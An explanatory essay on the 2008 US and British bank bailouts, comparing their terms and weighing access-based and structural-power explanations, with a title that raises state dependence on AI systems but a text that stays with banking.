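# The 2008 bank bailouts and what they suggest about states that depend on a few AI systems

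## The 2008 rescues and what it means for a state to depend on its banks

In October 2008, the British and American governments launched emergency programmes, six days apart, that put public money into their largest banks to keep the financial system from collapsing. Britain put £37 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), HBOS and Lloyds TSB. The United States put $125 billion into nine banks as the first instalment of a larger scheme. Officials in both countries believed they had no real choice but to act, yet they set very different terms, and scholars still disagree about why. The bailouts also bear on the newer question of whether states could come to depend in a similar way on a few artificial intelligence systems and the companies that supply them.

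### Why an economy cannot do without its banks

A bank's failure disrupts its customers' lives more immediately than an airline's does, because they keep their money in the bank and pay their bills through it. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) describes how the collapse of a major bank can leave people and businesses unable to reach their savings, raise finance or make payments, and how the loss of confidence can then spread to other banks. HBOS and RBS had a combined balance sheet of about £3 trillion, more than twice what Britain produced in a year. American banks were smaller relative to their economy, partly because much American finance runs through other institutions. Lawson and Kulam's *US Capital Purchase Program* (2021) puts their assets at roughly 68% of annual output in 2008.

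A bank can get into trouble by running short of liquidity, the cash to pay what falls due today, or by becoming insolvent, which means its assets are worth less than its debts.

Liquidity is a constant problem for banks because they take deposits that customers can withdraw on demand and lend the money out for years. Even a well-run bank could not repay all its depositors at once. Over the two decades before 2008, many banks had also begun to use wholesale funding, which consists of short- and medium-term loans from other financial institutions, and they had to keep replacing these loans as they expired. Such a bank could suffer a run if its lenders declined to renew, even without depositors queuing to withdraw their money.

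The National Audit Office illustrates solvency with a bank that has assets of £100 billion: £50 billion of loans, £42 billion of securities such as government bonds, £6 billion of cash and £2 billion of other things. The bank owes £60 billion to depositors and £36 billion to other lenders. The remaining £4 billion is its capital, which belongs to the shareholders. If the loans lose a tenth of their value, or £5 billion, the bank's assets fall to £95 billion, but it still owes £96 billion. Its capital is now minus £1 billion, so it is insolvent, although its total assets have shrunk by only a twentieth. The example is realistic, since large British banks had capital of between 4% and 9% of their assets.

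A shortage of cash and insolvency need different remedies. A central bank can relieve a shortage of cash by lending against the bank's good assets, but lending does not fix insolvency. If the Bank of England lent £5 billion to the bank in the example, the bank would have £5 billion more cash and £5 billion more debt, and its capital would still be minus £1 billion. If an investor instead paid £5 billion for new shares, assets would rise to £100 billion, debts would stay at £96 billion and capital would return to £4 billion. This is a recapitalisation, in which a bank issues shares in exchange for new money so that it can absorb losses. In October 2008 the state was the investor of last resort.

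In a panic it is hard to tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash. A bank that is short of cash sells assets quickly at low prices, and the losses reduce its capital. Lenders who suspect that a bank is insolvent stop lending to it, so it runs out of cash even if they are wrong.

### From Lehman Brothers to the October plans

Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Some of the damage fell directly on firms that had lent to Lehman or had contracts with it. One lender was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Such funds buy short-term debt, and investors treat them as nearly as safe as cash. The fund had bought Lehman's commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that large companies sell to raise money. The day after the bankruptcy, it wrote that paper down to zero and could no longer pay investors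 back a full dollar for every dollar they had put in. Firms that had derivatives contracts with Lehman lost their protection against other risks and faced long disputes over collateral.

The run then spread to money market funds that held no Lehman debt. Investors left them "simply because they feared that their fellow investors would run first," according to *Crisis and Panic*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American investigation. Leaving early is prudent whatever a fund owns if the last investors out may get less than the first. To raise cash, the funds stopped buying commercial paper, including paper issued by ordinary companies. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, explained how Lehman's failure had made it hard for General Motors to borrow through these funds, in remarks reproduced by Crane Data, a publisher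 that covers them.

On the day of the bankruptcy another investment bank, Merrill Lynch, agreed to a $50 billion takeover by Bank of America, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG within hours. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled, mostly mortgage-related assets from financial institutions. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8%. Congress passed a revised law on 3 October, but by then officials were moving away from buying assets. According to Lawson and Kulam, officials concluded that they had no time to value the assets and that $700 billion would not have bought enough of them anyway. The law was broad enough to let them buy shares in the banks instead, and on 14 October the Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program to do so.

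The British government adopted the same remedy after a different series of events. The authorities had worried about HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender, since the autumn of 2007. On 16 September 2008 the Treasury considered telling HBOS that it would have to close to new business unless someone rescued it, and that night Lloyds TSB agreed to take it over. The National Audit Office records that from 1 October the Bank of England was secretly ready to lend to HBOS. At about the same time, internal Treasury papers described the capital position of RBS as reasonably strong. Less than a week later RBS also could not raise the funds it needed, and secret lending to the two banks later peaked at more than £60 billion. The Chancellor of the Exchequer announced a rescue of the whole sector on 8 October and the sums for each bank on 13 October.

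The British Treasury made a rough estimate of what would happen if the government did nothing. It applied averages from an International Monetary Fund study of past banking crises to Britain, which gave about £280 billion of lost output over four years and £200 billion of extra public borrowing. These figures are weaker evidence for a rescue than they seem, because the averages included heavy government spending on support for banks. They describe what a banking crisis costs even when the state steps in, so they cannot show how much a rescue saves. The National Audit Office thought an accurate figure impossible, but judged it highly likely that a major failure would have cost far more than the support did. Even without a precise estimate, the Treasury concluded, as the auditors put it, that there was no "do nothing" option.

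A firm in that position is too big to fail, meaning the government expects its collapse to do so much harm that it will pay to prevent it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010) describes American regulators using the same rationale for rescues before 1991. The status is troublesome because other people can see it and act on it. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss. For example, the Reserve Primary Fund's portfolio manager, Michael Luciano, told the commission that after the government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, he had assumed that it would save Lehman too.

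### What each government asked for its money

The rescue terms involved preference shares and warrants. A preference share pays a fixed dividend, which the bank must pay before it pays anything to its ordinary shareholders, and it usually carries no vote. It is rather like a loan, except that it counts as capital. Its holder gains nothing extra if the bank prospers. A warrant lets its holder share in that gain, because it is a right to buy ordinary shares later at a price fixed now. If that price is $20 and the shares recover to $30, the holder can make $10 on each.

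The table lists the main terms of the rescues, based on Lawson and Kulam for the United States and the National Audit Office for Britain, with further details from the sources discussed below.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who took state capital | Nine large banks at the outset | RBS, and the merging Lloyds TSB and HBOS |
| Amount | $125 billion | £37 billion |
| What the state bought | Preference shares without votes | £28 billion of ordinary shares, £9 billion of preference shares |
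| Dividend on preference shares | 5%, rising to 9% after five years | 12% |
| Warrants | Yes | No |
| Freedom to refuse | None in practice for the nine | Banks had to raise capital but could raise it privately |
| Seats on the board | Two, only if a bank missed six quarterly dividends | Three at RBS, two at Lloyds |
| Dividends to ordinary shareholders | No increase for three years without Treasury approval | None until the bank redeemed the preference shares |
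| Chief executives | All nine kept their jobs | RBS and HBOS lost theirs |

The American money first went to Citigroup, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo ($25 billion each), Bank of America ($15 billion), Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch ($10 billion each), Bank of New York Mellon ($3 billion) and State Street ($2 billion). Together these nine banks held about 55% of the country's banking assets. The scheme later opened to smaller banks on the same terms, and 707 institutions eventually took part.

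Officially, all the banks volunteered. The OCC's *Agencies Encourage Participation in Treasury's Capital Purchase Program* (2008), a joint release from two federal bank regulators, uses the word "voluntary". But for the nine banks that heard the offer together at the Treasury on 13 October, volunteering was a formality. Lawson and Kulam say that officials "strongly encouraged" them to accept as a group. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper goes further, writing that the government was able to force even the healthy ones to sign.

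Participation in the British rescue was also voluntary only in a limited sense. The government required eight large lenders to strengthen their capital but let them choose where to raise it. According to the Chancellor's statement, reproduced in Lords Hansard (2008), Barclays would raise more than £10 billion from private investors and by other measures. The Spanish bank Santander would move £1 billion into its British business, HSBC would raise £750 million, and the building society Nationwide would add £500 million. Standard Chartered had already met its target, and the other three lenders turned to the state for capital.

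Comparisons of the two schemes often begin with the dividend on preference shares, which was 5% in the United States and 12% in Britain. On $25 billion, the amount Citigroup received, those rates come to $1.25 billion and $3 billion a year. But the British rate applied to less than a quarter of the British money, and both rescued groups had redeemed their preference shares by the end of 2009. The government spent the rest on ordinary shares, which pay no fixed return and rise or fall with the bank. This was a late change from the plan of 8 October, when the government had spoken of preference shares. When the details came out five days later, Baroness Noakes, for the opposition, asked in the House of Lords why there had been "no hint" of stakes large enough to control a bank. Britain took no warrants, but this was less of a concession than it sounds, because a government that holds ordinary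 shares already has a claim on any recovery. Britain's claim covered only the banks that had needed rescuing, though, which would matter a good deal when the two countries came to count their gains and losses.

The two prices also had opposite purposes. The US Treasury said it chose 5% to encourage institutions across the country to join, because the programme could work only if a broad range of banks took the money. The British authorities wanted banks to buy back their preference shares quickly. The European Commission's *Financial Support Measures to the Banking Industry in the UK* (2008), which approved the scheme under European state aid rules, records that they undertook to encourage this through a return of around 12%, a ban on ordinary dividends, or both. So the gap in price may reflect these different aims more than how hard each government bargained.

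Concern about moral hazard also favoured the British approach. The National Audit Office says that the authorities tried to limit moral hazard by making the owners and senior managers of failed banks bear the cost first, as far as possible. The rescued banks could pay their directors no cash bonuses for 2008. They also had to keep lending to homebuyers and small businesses available at 2007 levels, which critics in the Lords found odd because 2007 was the height of the boom. American officials worried more about deterring banks from taking part, so the Treasury at first limited pay only for the five highest-paid executives at each bank. Harsh terms discourage future risk-taking, but they also discourage banks from accepting capital they may need, and in October 2008 no government could avoid that trade-off.

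### Why banks take guarantees gladly and capital reluctantly

Both governments also offered other kinds of help, which banks were much happier to accept. In Britain the Treasury offered to guarantee up to £250 billion of new borrowing by banks. The Treasury would repay a guaranteed loan if the bank failed to, so banks could borrow again from lenders who no longer trusted them. For this, a bank paid a fee of 0.5% a year plus a charge based on how risky investors had judged it over the previous twelve months. The Bank of England also ran a scheme that let banks swap unsellable mortgage-backed securities for Treasury bills, which they could sell. All the big lenders signed up, and the Bank did not disclose how much any of them used the scheme.

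Unlike these measures, capital from the state changes who owns the bank. The government's £15 billion of ordinary shares in RBS could have given it 63% of the bank, leaving the existing shareholders with 37%. They could limit this dilution by buying some of the new shares, but few investors wanted to put more money into RBS that month. The bank's executives also had a new owner, the government, which had views on bonuses, dividends and lending.

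Under the British rules, as the European Commission describes them, a bank that took state capital accepted conditions on directors' pay, board appointments, mortgage lending and growth, while a bank that used only the guarantee normally accepted just the limit on growth. A bank still had to reach the required level of capital to qualify for the guarantee, which gave the government some leverage even over banks that did not want state capital. Any bank able to find private investors had good reason to raise capital from them and then apply for the guarantee.

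Investors may also take a bank's request for new capital as a sign that its loans are worse than it has disclosed. If only the banks in real need accept the state's offer, investors will treat acceptance as an admission of weakness. A middling bank that could have used the money then stays away to protect its reputation, which leaves a weaker group in the scheme and makes joining look even worse. American officials dealt with this problem by including all nine banks at once, so that nobody could tell the strong from the weak by looking at the list. Britain required all eight banks to raise capital for the same reason, but this worked less well because anyone could see which three had gone to the government for it.

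### Two kinds of power, and two kinds of bank

Political scientists who study the bailouts distinguish a bank's structural power over government, which comes from its place in the economy, from the influence it gains through actions such as lobbying. RBS had structural power on 7 October 2008. The bank did not have to persuade the Treasury that its closure would be a disaster, because its balance sheet was so large and it had so many customers that this was already clear.

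Instrumental power comes from lobbying, donations, personal ties and access to officials. When Lloyds TSB agreed to take over HBOS, it thought it important to avoid a review by the competition authorities, since the merged bank would have about 30% of the British mortgage market. To the extent that contacts with ministers helped it avoid an inquiry, that was instrumental power. The case also shows how difficult it is to separate instrumental from structural power in practice, because the government badly wanted a buyer for HBOS and could have refused a request from Lloyds far more easily outside a crisis.

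A state needs its large banks, but a bank that earns most of its income in one country also needs the long-term goodwill of that country's regulators. Culpepper therefore treats structural power as mutual dependence, and uses it to explain why HSBC, which did most of its business abroad, could refuse British public money when American banks could not refuse money from their own government.

That argument concerns healthy banks and does not apply to RBS. By the second week of October RBS was surviving on secret loans from the Bank of England, and under a law passed that February the Treasury could take a failing bank into public ownership. RBS therefore had no outside option, meaning nothing to fall back on if it refused the government's offer. It was also the kind of bank whose collapse the government most needed to prevent. That importance guaranteed that someone would keep its branches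 open and its payments moving, but not that the shareholders would keep control or that the chief executive would keep his job. He stepped down on the day the terms came out, as Morningstar's *RBS, HBOS and Lloyds Get £37bn* (2008) reported. The harsh terms for RBS are thus poor evidence that British banks in general were weak in their dealings with the state. Banks that could have managed without the money provide a better test.

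Even that group is hard to define. The American Treasury described all nine of its first recipients as healthy, but by mid-January 2009 it had given Citigroup and Bank of America another $20 billion each. The British Treasury's view of RBS was out of date in under a week. Timothy Geithner, who became Treasury Secretary in 2009, said in an interview quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that none of the biggest American banks would have survived if the government had done nothing to stop the panic. If he was right, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo could perhaps have done without the government's capital, but they were healthy only on the assumption that the state would rescue the others.

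Scholars have explained the different terms in three ways. One view, which Culpepper calls the conventional wisdom about the American bailout, is that the largest financial institutions had captured the government that was supposed to regulate them. Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, argue that both governments wanted to recapitalise the whole industry, and that the British plan failed because one bank earned enough abroad to refuse. Woll (2016) doubts that differences in lobbying can explain the variation between countries, and finds that banks did best where they failed to organise and left the government to carry the burden. All three accept that the banks were too important to abandon and that both states felt bound to act, but they disagree about what decided the terms.

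## The view that access to officials set the terms

The most common explanation for the generous American terms is that the officials who wrote them were too close to the bankers who benefited. The economist Simon Johnson and James Kwak argued this in a magazine article, *The Quiet Coup*, and Johnson (2009) developed the case in testimony to Congress. Neil Barofsky reached a similar view as special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), where he audited the Treasury's use of the $700 billion that Congress had approved for the rescue.

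### From money to shared beliefs

Johnson starts with the growth of American finance. In 1986 the financial sector earned 19% of domestic corporate profits, and in the 2000s its share reached 41%. Pay in the sector matched the average for private industry until the early 1980s, but by 2007 it was 181% of that average. Banks and securities firms used some of this wealth to become some of the largest campaign donors. Johnson does not claim that they bought the bailout, however. He thinks they had less need to buy favours than tobacco companies did, because people in Washington already agreed with them.

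One reason for this agreement was that people moved between banking and government. Robert Rubin was co-chairman of Goldman Sachs, then Treasury Secretary under President Clinton, and later held a senior post at Citigroup. Henry Paulson ran Goldman Sachs before he ran the Treasury. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JP Morgan, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the branch of the central bank that brokered JP Morgan's purchase of Bear Stearns in March 2008.

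Johnson argues that this contact mattered mainly because it changed officials' beliefs. They came to assume that large banks understood their own risks and that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country. He quotes Ben Bernanke's remark in 2006 that banks of all sizes had made "substantial strides" in measuring and managing risk. Johnson calls this "cultural capture" and stresses that it required neither bribes nor threats. An official with these beliefs has little reason to replace a bank's managers, who seem best able to repair it. The beliefs can also outlast a change of government, and Johnson uses this to explain why the Obama administration was as gentle with the banks as its predecessor.

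Johnson's main evidence on price is Warren Buffett's investment in Goldman Sachs a few weeks before the Treasury's. Buffett got a higher rate of return and a much better deal on options to buy shares. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because the Treasury charged every bank the same low price to attract as many as possible. That does not explain the terms of the later rescues of individual banks. According to Johnson, the government guaranteed assets at Citigroup and Bank of America for much less than the market would have charged. In February 2009 it also converted its preference shares in Citigroup into ordinary shares at well above the market price.

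Some of Johnson's examples fit a theory of structural power better than his account of political influence. He says that Bank of America won its second bailout package partly by threatening to abandon its takeover of Merrill Lynch, although he admits that the details are murky. Such a threat works because of the damage the bank would cause by carrying it out, whether or not the bank has connections at the Treasury.

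Barofsky's account is closer to Johnson's idea of shared beliefs. He told the radio programme The Takeaway, in *Neil Barofsky* (2012), that the Treasury's culture involved "deference, and almost a deification" of the executives at large financial institutions. He had been less sure of the cause when he left office. In *Where the Bailout Went Wrong* (2011), he said that TARP had failed to meet some of its most important goals. He attributed the Treasury's mismanagement to "incompetence, timidity or a mind-set too closely aligned with the banks", and only the last of these is capture. In the same article he credited TARP with helping to save the financial system at a relatively modest cost.

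### What the studies of connected banks found

Duchin and Sosyura (2011) tested part of this view in *The Politics of Government Investment*, asking whether politically connected banks were more likely to receive money from the Capital Purchase Program, the TARP scheme that bought bank shares. Regulators did not publish a list of applicants, so the two economists compiled one from company filings, press releases and phone calls. They found out whether 537 of the 600 eligible listed firms had applied, then excluded the giant banks in the program's first wave, leaving 529. Of these, 424 applied, 337 won approval and 286 took the money.

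The table shows how much each kind of connection raised an applicant's chance of approval, after allowing for factors such as its size and financial health.

| Connection | Rise in chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying spending one standard deviation higher, relative to the bank's size | 7.6 points |
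| Campaign donations one standard deviation higher, relative to the bank's size | 5.0 points |

To check whether connected banks were stronger or more important in ways that the data missed, Duchin and Sosyura looked at connections that should not have helped, such as donations to challengers who lost in the 2008 congressional election, or lobbying of agencies with no role in the programme. These had little effect on approval. They also tested a more benign explanation, that connections helped officials learn which banks were sound. If so, the connected banks should have performed better afterwards, but they performed worse. The quarterly share returns of the best-connected 25% of recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to those of the least connected 25%.

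OneUnited, a small Boston bank, shows how a connection to an official could help a bank. It had run out of capital, and a regulator had ordered it to stop poor lending practices and abuses of management pay. It still received about $12 million in bailout money in December 2008, and it missed every dividend payment to the Treasury over the next two years. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee and represented the bank's home state, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the TARP law to help it.

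This is good evidence that access affected which banks got money. It is much weaker evidence about the terms, because all listed banks in the programme paid the same dividend rate and gave warrants over shares worth 15% of the investment, so a well-placed director could not get a bank a lower rate. The study also cannot explain the treatment of the first nine banks, since the Treasury wanted all of them to take part.

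Acemoglu, Johnson, Kwak and colleagues (2016), in *The value of connections in turbulent times*, used share prices instead. They studied how shares in financial firms with ties to Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, moved when news broke in November 2008 that he would be nominated as Treasury Secretary. An earlier draft describes several ways of measuring these ties, including whether Geithner had met a firm's executives in 2007 and 2008, and whether he sat with them on the boards of non-profit organisations. Connected firms had an abnormal return, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements do not explain, of about 6% in one full day of trading and about 12% by the tenth day. Their shares then did unusually badly when it emerged that tax problems might derail his confirmation.

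The later fall makes coincidence less likely, because the same firms' shares rose and fell with Geithner's prospects. But share prices reflect what investors expected from him, and investors could have been wrong about what he would do. The Treasury had also set the terms for the first nine banks more than a month before the nomination, so the study is mainly evidence about the favours investors expected after that.

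Donations also had some bearing on whether there would be a rescue fund. In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010) found that House members who received more from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the TARP law. Conservative members responded less to donors and to constituents, which Mian and colleagues take as a sign that ideology can hold politicians back from intervening even in a severe crisis. It is hard to know how much the money changed votes, since donors also favour politicians who already agree with them. The House rejected the first version of the law, so the donations' influence clearly had limits. Members were voting on a plan to buy troubled assets, and the Treasury later chose the terms for buying bank shares.

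### The payments to AIG's trading partners

Critics who say officials favoured the banks often cite the case of AIG, an insurance company. AIG had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance, on securities backed mostly by subprime mortgages. The buyers, known as its counterparties, included Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, the Swiss bank UBS and the French bank Société Générale. If the securities lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, AIG had to give the buyers cash as collateral. Geithner (2010), in *Written Testimony*, compared this to insuring a $200,000 house and having to give the owner $75,000 if its price dropped to $125,000.

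By early November 2008 AIG had drawn about $61 billion of its $85 billion emergency loan from the New York Fed, and the collateral payments were a large part of the problem. On 10 November it was due to announce a quarterly loss of about $25 billion. The rating agencies had warned that they would downgrade AIG unless it announced a solution at the same time, and a downgrade would force it to hand over still more cash.

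The New York Fed decided to buy the securities and cancel the insurance. Through a new company called Maiden Lane III, it and AIG paid the counterparties $27.1 billion, roughly what the securities were then worth, and let them keep $35 billion of collateral. The total was $62.1 billion, the full face value of the securities. In Geithner's example, the owner keeps the $75,000 and sells the house for $125,000.

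Before agreeing to this, New York Fed staff spent two days phoning the eight largest counterparties to ask for a discount. UBS offered 2% if all the others did the same, and the other seven refused. A 2% discount on the whole amount would have saved about $1.2 billion. Geithner accepted his staff's recommendation to stop asking.

*Statement of Neil Barofsky* (2010) contrasts these phone calls with the meeting at the Treasury a few weeks earlier. At the meeting, officials gathered the chief executives of nine banks in one room and used their full authority as regulators to get the banks to accept capital. In the calls, staff asked some of the same banks to give up money but stressed that any concession was voluntary, and neither Geithner nor Bernanke took part. PBS (2009), covering Barofsky's audit, noted that the government also pressed creditors of General Motors and Chrysler for concessions.

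The New York Fed's conduct added to the suspicion. *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010), a report by the Republican minority of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, quotes an internal email from the day after the announcement, in which an official did not want to reveal that the banks had received full value "unless absolutely necessary". GAO, Congress's auditor, later found in *Financial Crisis* that accounts of the negotiations were inconsistent. Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011) quotes GAO's finding that the New York Fed stopped negotiating before some counterparties had replied.

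Officials answered that they had almost nothing to bargain with. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, made this argument in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*. The usual threat in such a negotiation is bankruptcy, but nobody would have believed it because the government had just rescued AIG to prevent one. Most counterparties would have lost little in a bankruptcy anyway, because they already held both the collateral and the securities. Baxter also thought that threatening banks with regulatory action to win a commercial dispute would be an abuse of power. Such threats would have worked only on banks that the Federal Reserve supervised, so American banks would have received less than foreign ones for the same contracts.

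Much of this defence is persuasive for November, but the counterparties had been more exposed in September. AIG provided some of the collateral that later protected them only after the rescue, partly with money from the New York Fed's loan. The best time to ask for concessions was therefore before that loan, when the counterparties still stood to lose heavily from a bankruptcy. According to Barofsky, the New York Fed had expected private lenders to save AIG and had made no other plan, so it had only hours to decide.

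Foreign banks received full value without needing Goldman Sachs's connections in Washington, which further complicates the view that access set the terms. The New York Fed said that the French banks' regulator had refused to allow a discount, although French officials later told Barofsky that they had been open to more talks. The New York Fed insisted on treating all counterparties alike, so one refusal was enough to block a discount for everyone. Shared beliefs may explain why officials put equal treatment and contract rights ahead of a better price, but Barofsky said it was impossible to know whether tougher bargaining would have saved money. The New York Fed eventually recovered its loans to Maiden Lane III and a sister company with a combined gain of about $9.4 billion, which shows that the loans were sound, but a discount would have made the gain larger.

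### The difficulty with Britain

The access view best explains which smaller banks got money, where Duchin and Sosyura's evidence is strong. It may also explain why so few American bankers lost their jobs. The government was able to remove executives, since it forced out AIG's chief executive and took almost 80% of the company. Yet in July 2009, after three rescues of Citigroup, Johnson told Congress that few top bank executives had been fired. The bankers' defenders can reply that the nine banks were officially healthy in October 2008, whereas AIG, RBS and HBOS were failing when they were rescued, but this argument is weak for Citigroup.

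Homeowners fared worse than banks, as the view would predict. The Treasury had promised to use TARP to preserve homeownership, but by March 2012 its main programme had fewer than 800,000 ongoing permanent mortgage modifications (Barofsky 2012, *Bungled Bank Bailout Leaves Behind Righteous Anger*). But an explanation based on structural power predicts much the same result, because no single household could bring down the financial system by defaulting.

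The British case fits this view less well. Unlike Paulson, the Chancellor had not run an investment bank, and British banks are usually thought to have had less access to government than Wall Street did. None of the studies above measures access in Britain, so how much less is uncertain. But if access decided the terms, Britain's healthy banks should have been less able than America's to get what they wanted. Instead, HSBC and Barclays stayed out of state ownership, while JP Morgan, whose chief executive sat on the New York Fed's board, had to take $25 billion from the government.

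A defender of the access view could say that JP Morgan had little reason to resist such cheap money. That might explain the price, but it does not explain why the American government could insist that banks take part while the British government let banks find their own investors. Culpepper and Reinke attribute that difference to where the banks earned their income, and Woll attributes it to whether the banks acted together.

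## The view that banks earning abroad could refuse terms

Culpepper and Reinke argue that where each bank earned its money explains why JP Morgan took state capital and HSBC did not. JP Morgan could not risk a long quarrel with American regulators because most of its future income depended on them. HSBC could fall out with the British authorities and still keep most of its business. On this view, Wall Street's banks, despite their money and connections in Washington, were in a weaker position than Britain's healthy banks.

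### Power that a bank has to use

In older theories, structural power works automatically. Charles Lindblom, the political scientist most closely associated with the idea, wrote of an "automatic punishing recoil". If a government adopts a policy that businesses dislike, they invest less and growth slows. Politicians expect this, so they avoid the policy even when nobody lobbies them. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who study the political influence of wealth in the United States, accepted that this fear rules some options out. But they argued that lobbying and other instrumental power determine which of the remaining options a government chooses.

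Culpepper and Reinke think this argument mixes up where power comes from with how it operates. Structural and instrumental power can each work automatically or as a deliberate strategy.

| | Automatic (the bank need not do anything) | Strategic (the bank has to use it) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Officials avoid a policy because they expect banks to invest less or leave | A bank refuses the government's offer because it can afford to |
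| Instrumental | Officials favour banks because they used to work for one, or hope to | Lobbying and campaign donations |

They compare a bank to a poker player. Structural power is her cards. Instrumental power is everything else that helps her win, such as a good poker face or opponents who go easy on her because she might offer them a job. Good cards win the hand only if she plays them. This makes the theory easier to check than Lindblom's, because a bank that uses structural power strategically has to tell the government no, and the people present will remember the refusal.

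### The outside option

Whether a bank can refuse a deal depends on its outside option, a game theory term for what it would get if it refused. To have a good outside option, a bank needs enough income elsewhere to withstand whatever an angry regulator does to it in one country. It does not need to threaten to leave that country. Banks can legally leave London or New York quite easily, but they would lose the profits they make there.

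The bank's choice can be written as an inequality. It refuses state capital if

C > r × d × Y

C is the harm that accepting the money would do to the bank, minus any benefit. The harms include a smaller stake for existing shareholders, interference from a new owner and the stigma of a bailout. Y is the income the bank expects to earn worldwide, d is the share of Y it earns in the regulator's country, and r is the fraction of that domestic income the regulator could destroy.

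Suppose two banks each expect future income worth $100 billion. Accepting state capital would cost either bank $5 billion, but if it refuses, a hostile regulator could destroy a tenth of what it earns at home. The first bank earns all its income at home, so refusing would cost it $10 billion, and it accepts. The second earns only 22% of its income at home, so refusing would cost it $2.2 billion, and it turns the money down.

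For a failing bank such as RBS, C is negative, so it accepts the terms regardless of where it earns its income. One observer told Culpepper and Reinke that Fred Goodwin, the chief executive of RBS, had called the talks "a drive-by shooting, not a negotiation".

The inequality also helps to explain why they look at the share of income a bank earns at home rather than the amount. HSBC's British business was large in absolute terms. But a government stake in the parent company would have affected the whole group, which operated in 85 countries and territories, while a British regulator could hurt it mainly in Britain. If the harm from accepting terms grows with the size of the whole bank, and the harm from refusing them grows with the size of its domestic business, the share is roughly the right measure.

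### Four countries and five banks

Culpepper and Reinke studied the United States and Britain in detail, then extended the argument to France and Germany. They reconstructed the negotiations step by step from documents, interviews with senior policymakers, and figures on where the large banks earned their revenue. They chose a financial crisis because the bargaining takes place in a few meetings over a few days. In ordinary times, so much money flows from finance into politics that any other source of influence is hard to see.

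Britain and the United States are useful to compare because they had similar market economies and the world's two leading financial centres, but American banks spent far more on politics. Explanations based on lobbying and on outside options therefore predict opposite results for the two countries' healthy banks.

The table gives the shares of income that Culpepper and Reinke report for five banks, and what each bank did in the autumn of 2008.

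| Bank | Share of income earned at home | Response to state capital |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo (United States) | 100% | Accepted after protesting |
| JP Morgan (United States) | 75% | Accepted |
| BNP Paribas (France) | 47% | Accepted |
| Deutsche Bank (Germany) | 27% | Refused |
| HSBC (Britain) | 22% | Refused |

The theory predicts this pattern. The exact figures depend on what one counts, and HSBC itself put Britain's share of its 2007 profits at about a quarter. The order of the banks would still be the same.

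### The meeting of 13 October

On 13 October 2008, the chief executives of nine banks met Henry Paulson at the Treasury in Washington. He hosted the meeting with three of their regulators: Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Each banker received a one-page agreement to sell shares to the government. Landler and Dash (2008) reported in *Drama Behind a $250 Billion Banking Deal* that Paulson told them to sign it before they left.

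According to Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who helped design the scheme at the Treasury, in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, the New York Fed had chosen the nine banks, and the Treasury set aside nine senior officials' offices so that each chief executive could speak privately to his board and lawyers. All nine signed, writing in their banks' names and the sums by hand on forms that Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, later obtained by suing the Treasury.

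Judicial Watch also obtained the talking points that officials had written for Paulson. These presented the capital as half of a package, together with an FDIC guarantee of the banks' new debt. Reason's *Paulson/Bernanke to Banks*, an article on the documents, quotes the line "Your firms need to agree to both." Paulson was also to say that opting out would leave a bank "vulnerable and exposed". If bankers still found the capital unappealing, he was to tell them that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance", as quoted in CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009).

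The talking points are better evidence of what Paulson was ready to say than of what he said. They also contain two different threats. The warning about being exposed concerns the market. Jester and colleagues explain that investors may flee any bank left out of a government guarantee, even if its regulators have nothing against it. Only the warning about the regulator fits Culpepper and Reinke's theory neatly. We cannot tell from the documents which warning worried the bankers more.

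JP Morgan's response is ambiguous as well. Culpepper and Reinke quote Jamie Dimon telling his board that taking the money was "asymmetrically bad for JP Morgan", presumably because it would help weaker rivals more. But Landler and Dash describe him as receptive at the meeting, where he did some sums in his head and thought the deal looked pretty good. Both accounts may be true, since a deal can be cheap for a bank and still help its competitors. Either way, it is unclear whether anyone had to force Dimon to accept.

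Wells Fargo is a better example. Its chairman, Richard Kovacevich, protested strongly that his bank was not in trouble like its New York rivals, but he signed anyway. The theory predicts this, because Wells Fargo earned all its income in the United States and so had the weakest bargaining position of the banks in the table.

### HSBC's refusal

According to Culpepper and Reinke, the British government, much like the American one, wanted every large bank to take state capital so that gains on the strong banks could help pay for losses on the weak ones. HSBC refused and warned that it would go to court if the government tried to force it. The government then let banks raise the capital for themselves.

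On 8 October, the day the Chancellor announced the rescue, HSBC (2008) welcomed it but said the bank had no plans to use the government's capital. Its British subsidiary would meet the new capital requirement from the group's own resources. HSBC also said it had lent other banks about £2 billion the day before, for three and six months. Few banks would then lend for that long.

HSBC still put £750 million into its British business, which a spokesman quoted by Retail Banker International said "fulfilled its agreed commitment" under the government's scheme. So British regulators could get HSBC to hold more capital in Britain, but not to accept the state as a shareholder. This fits the inequality quite well, because moving money within the group cost HSBC little, while a government stake would have affected its business everywhere.

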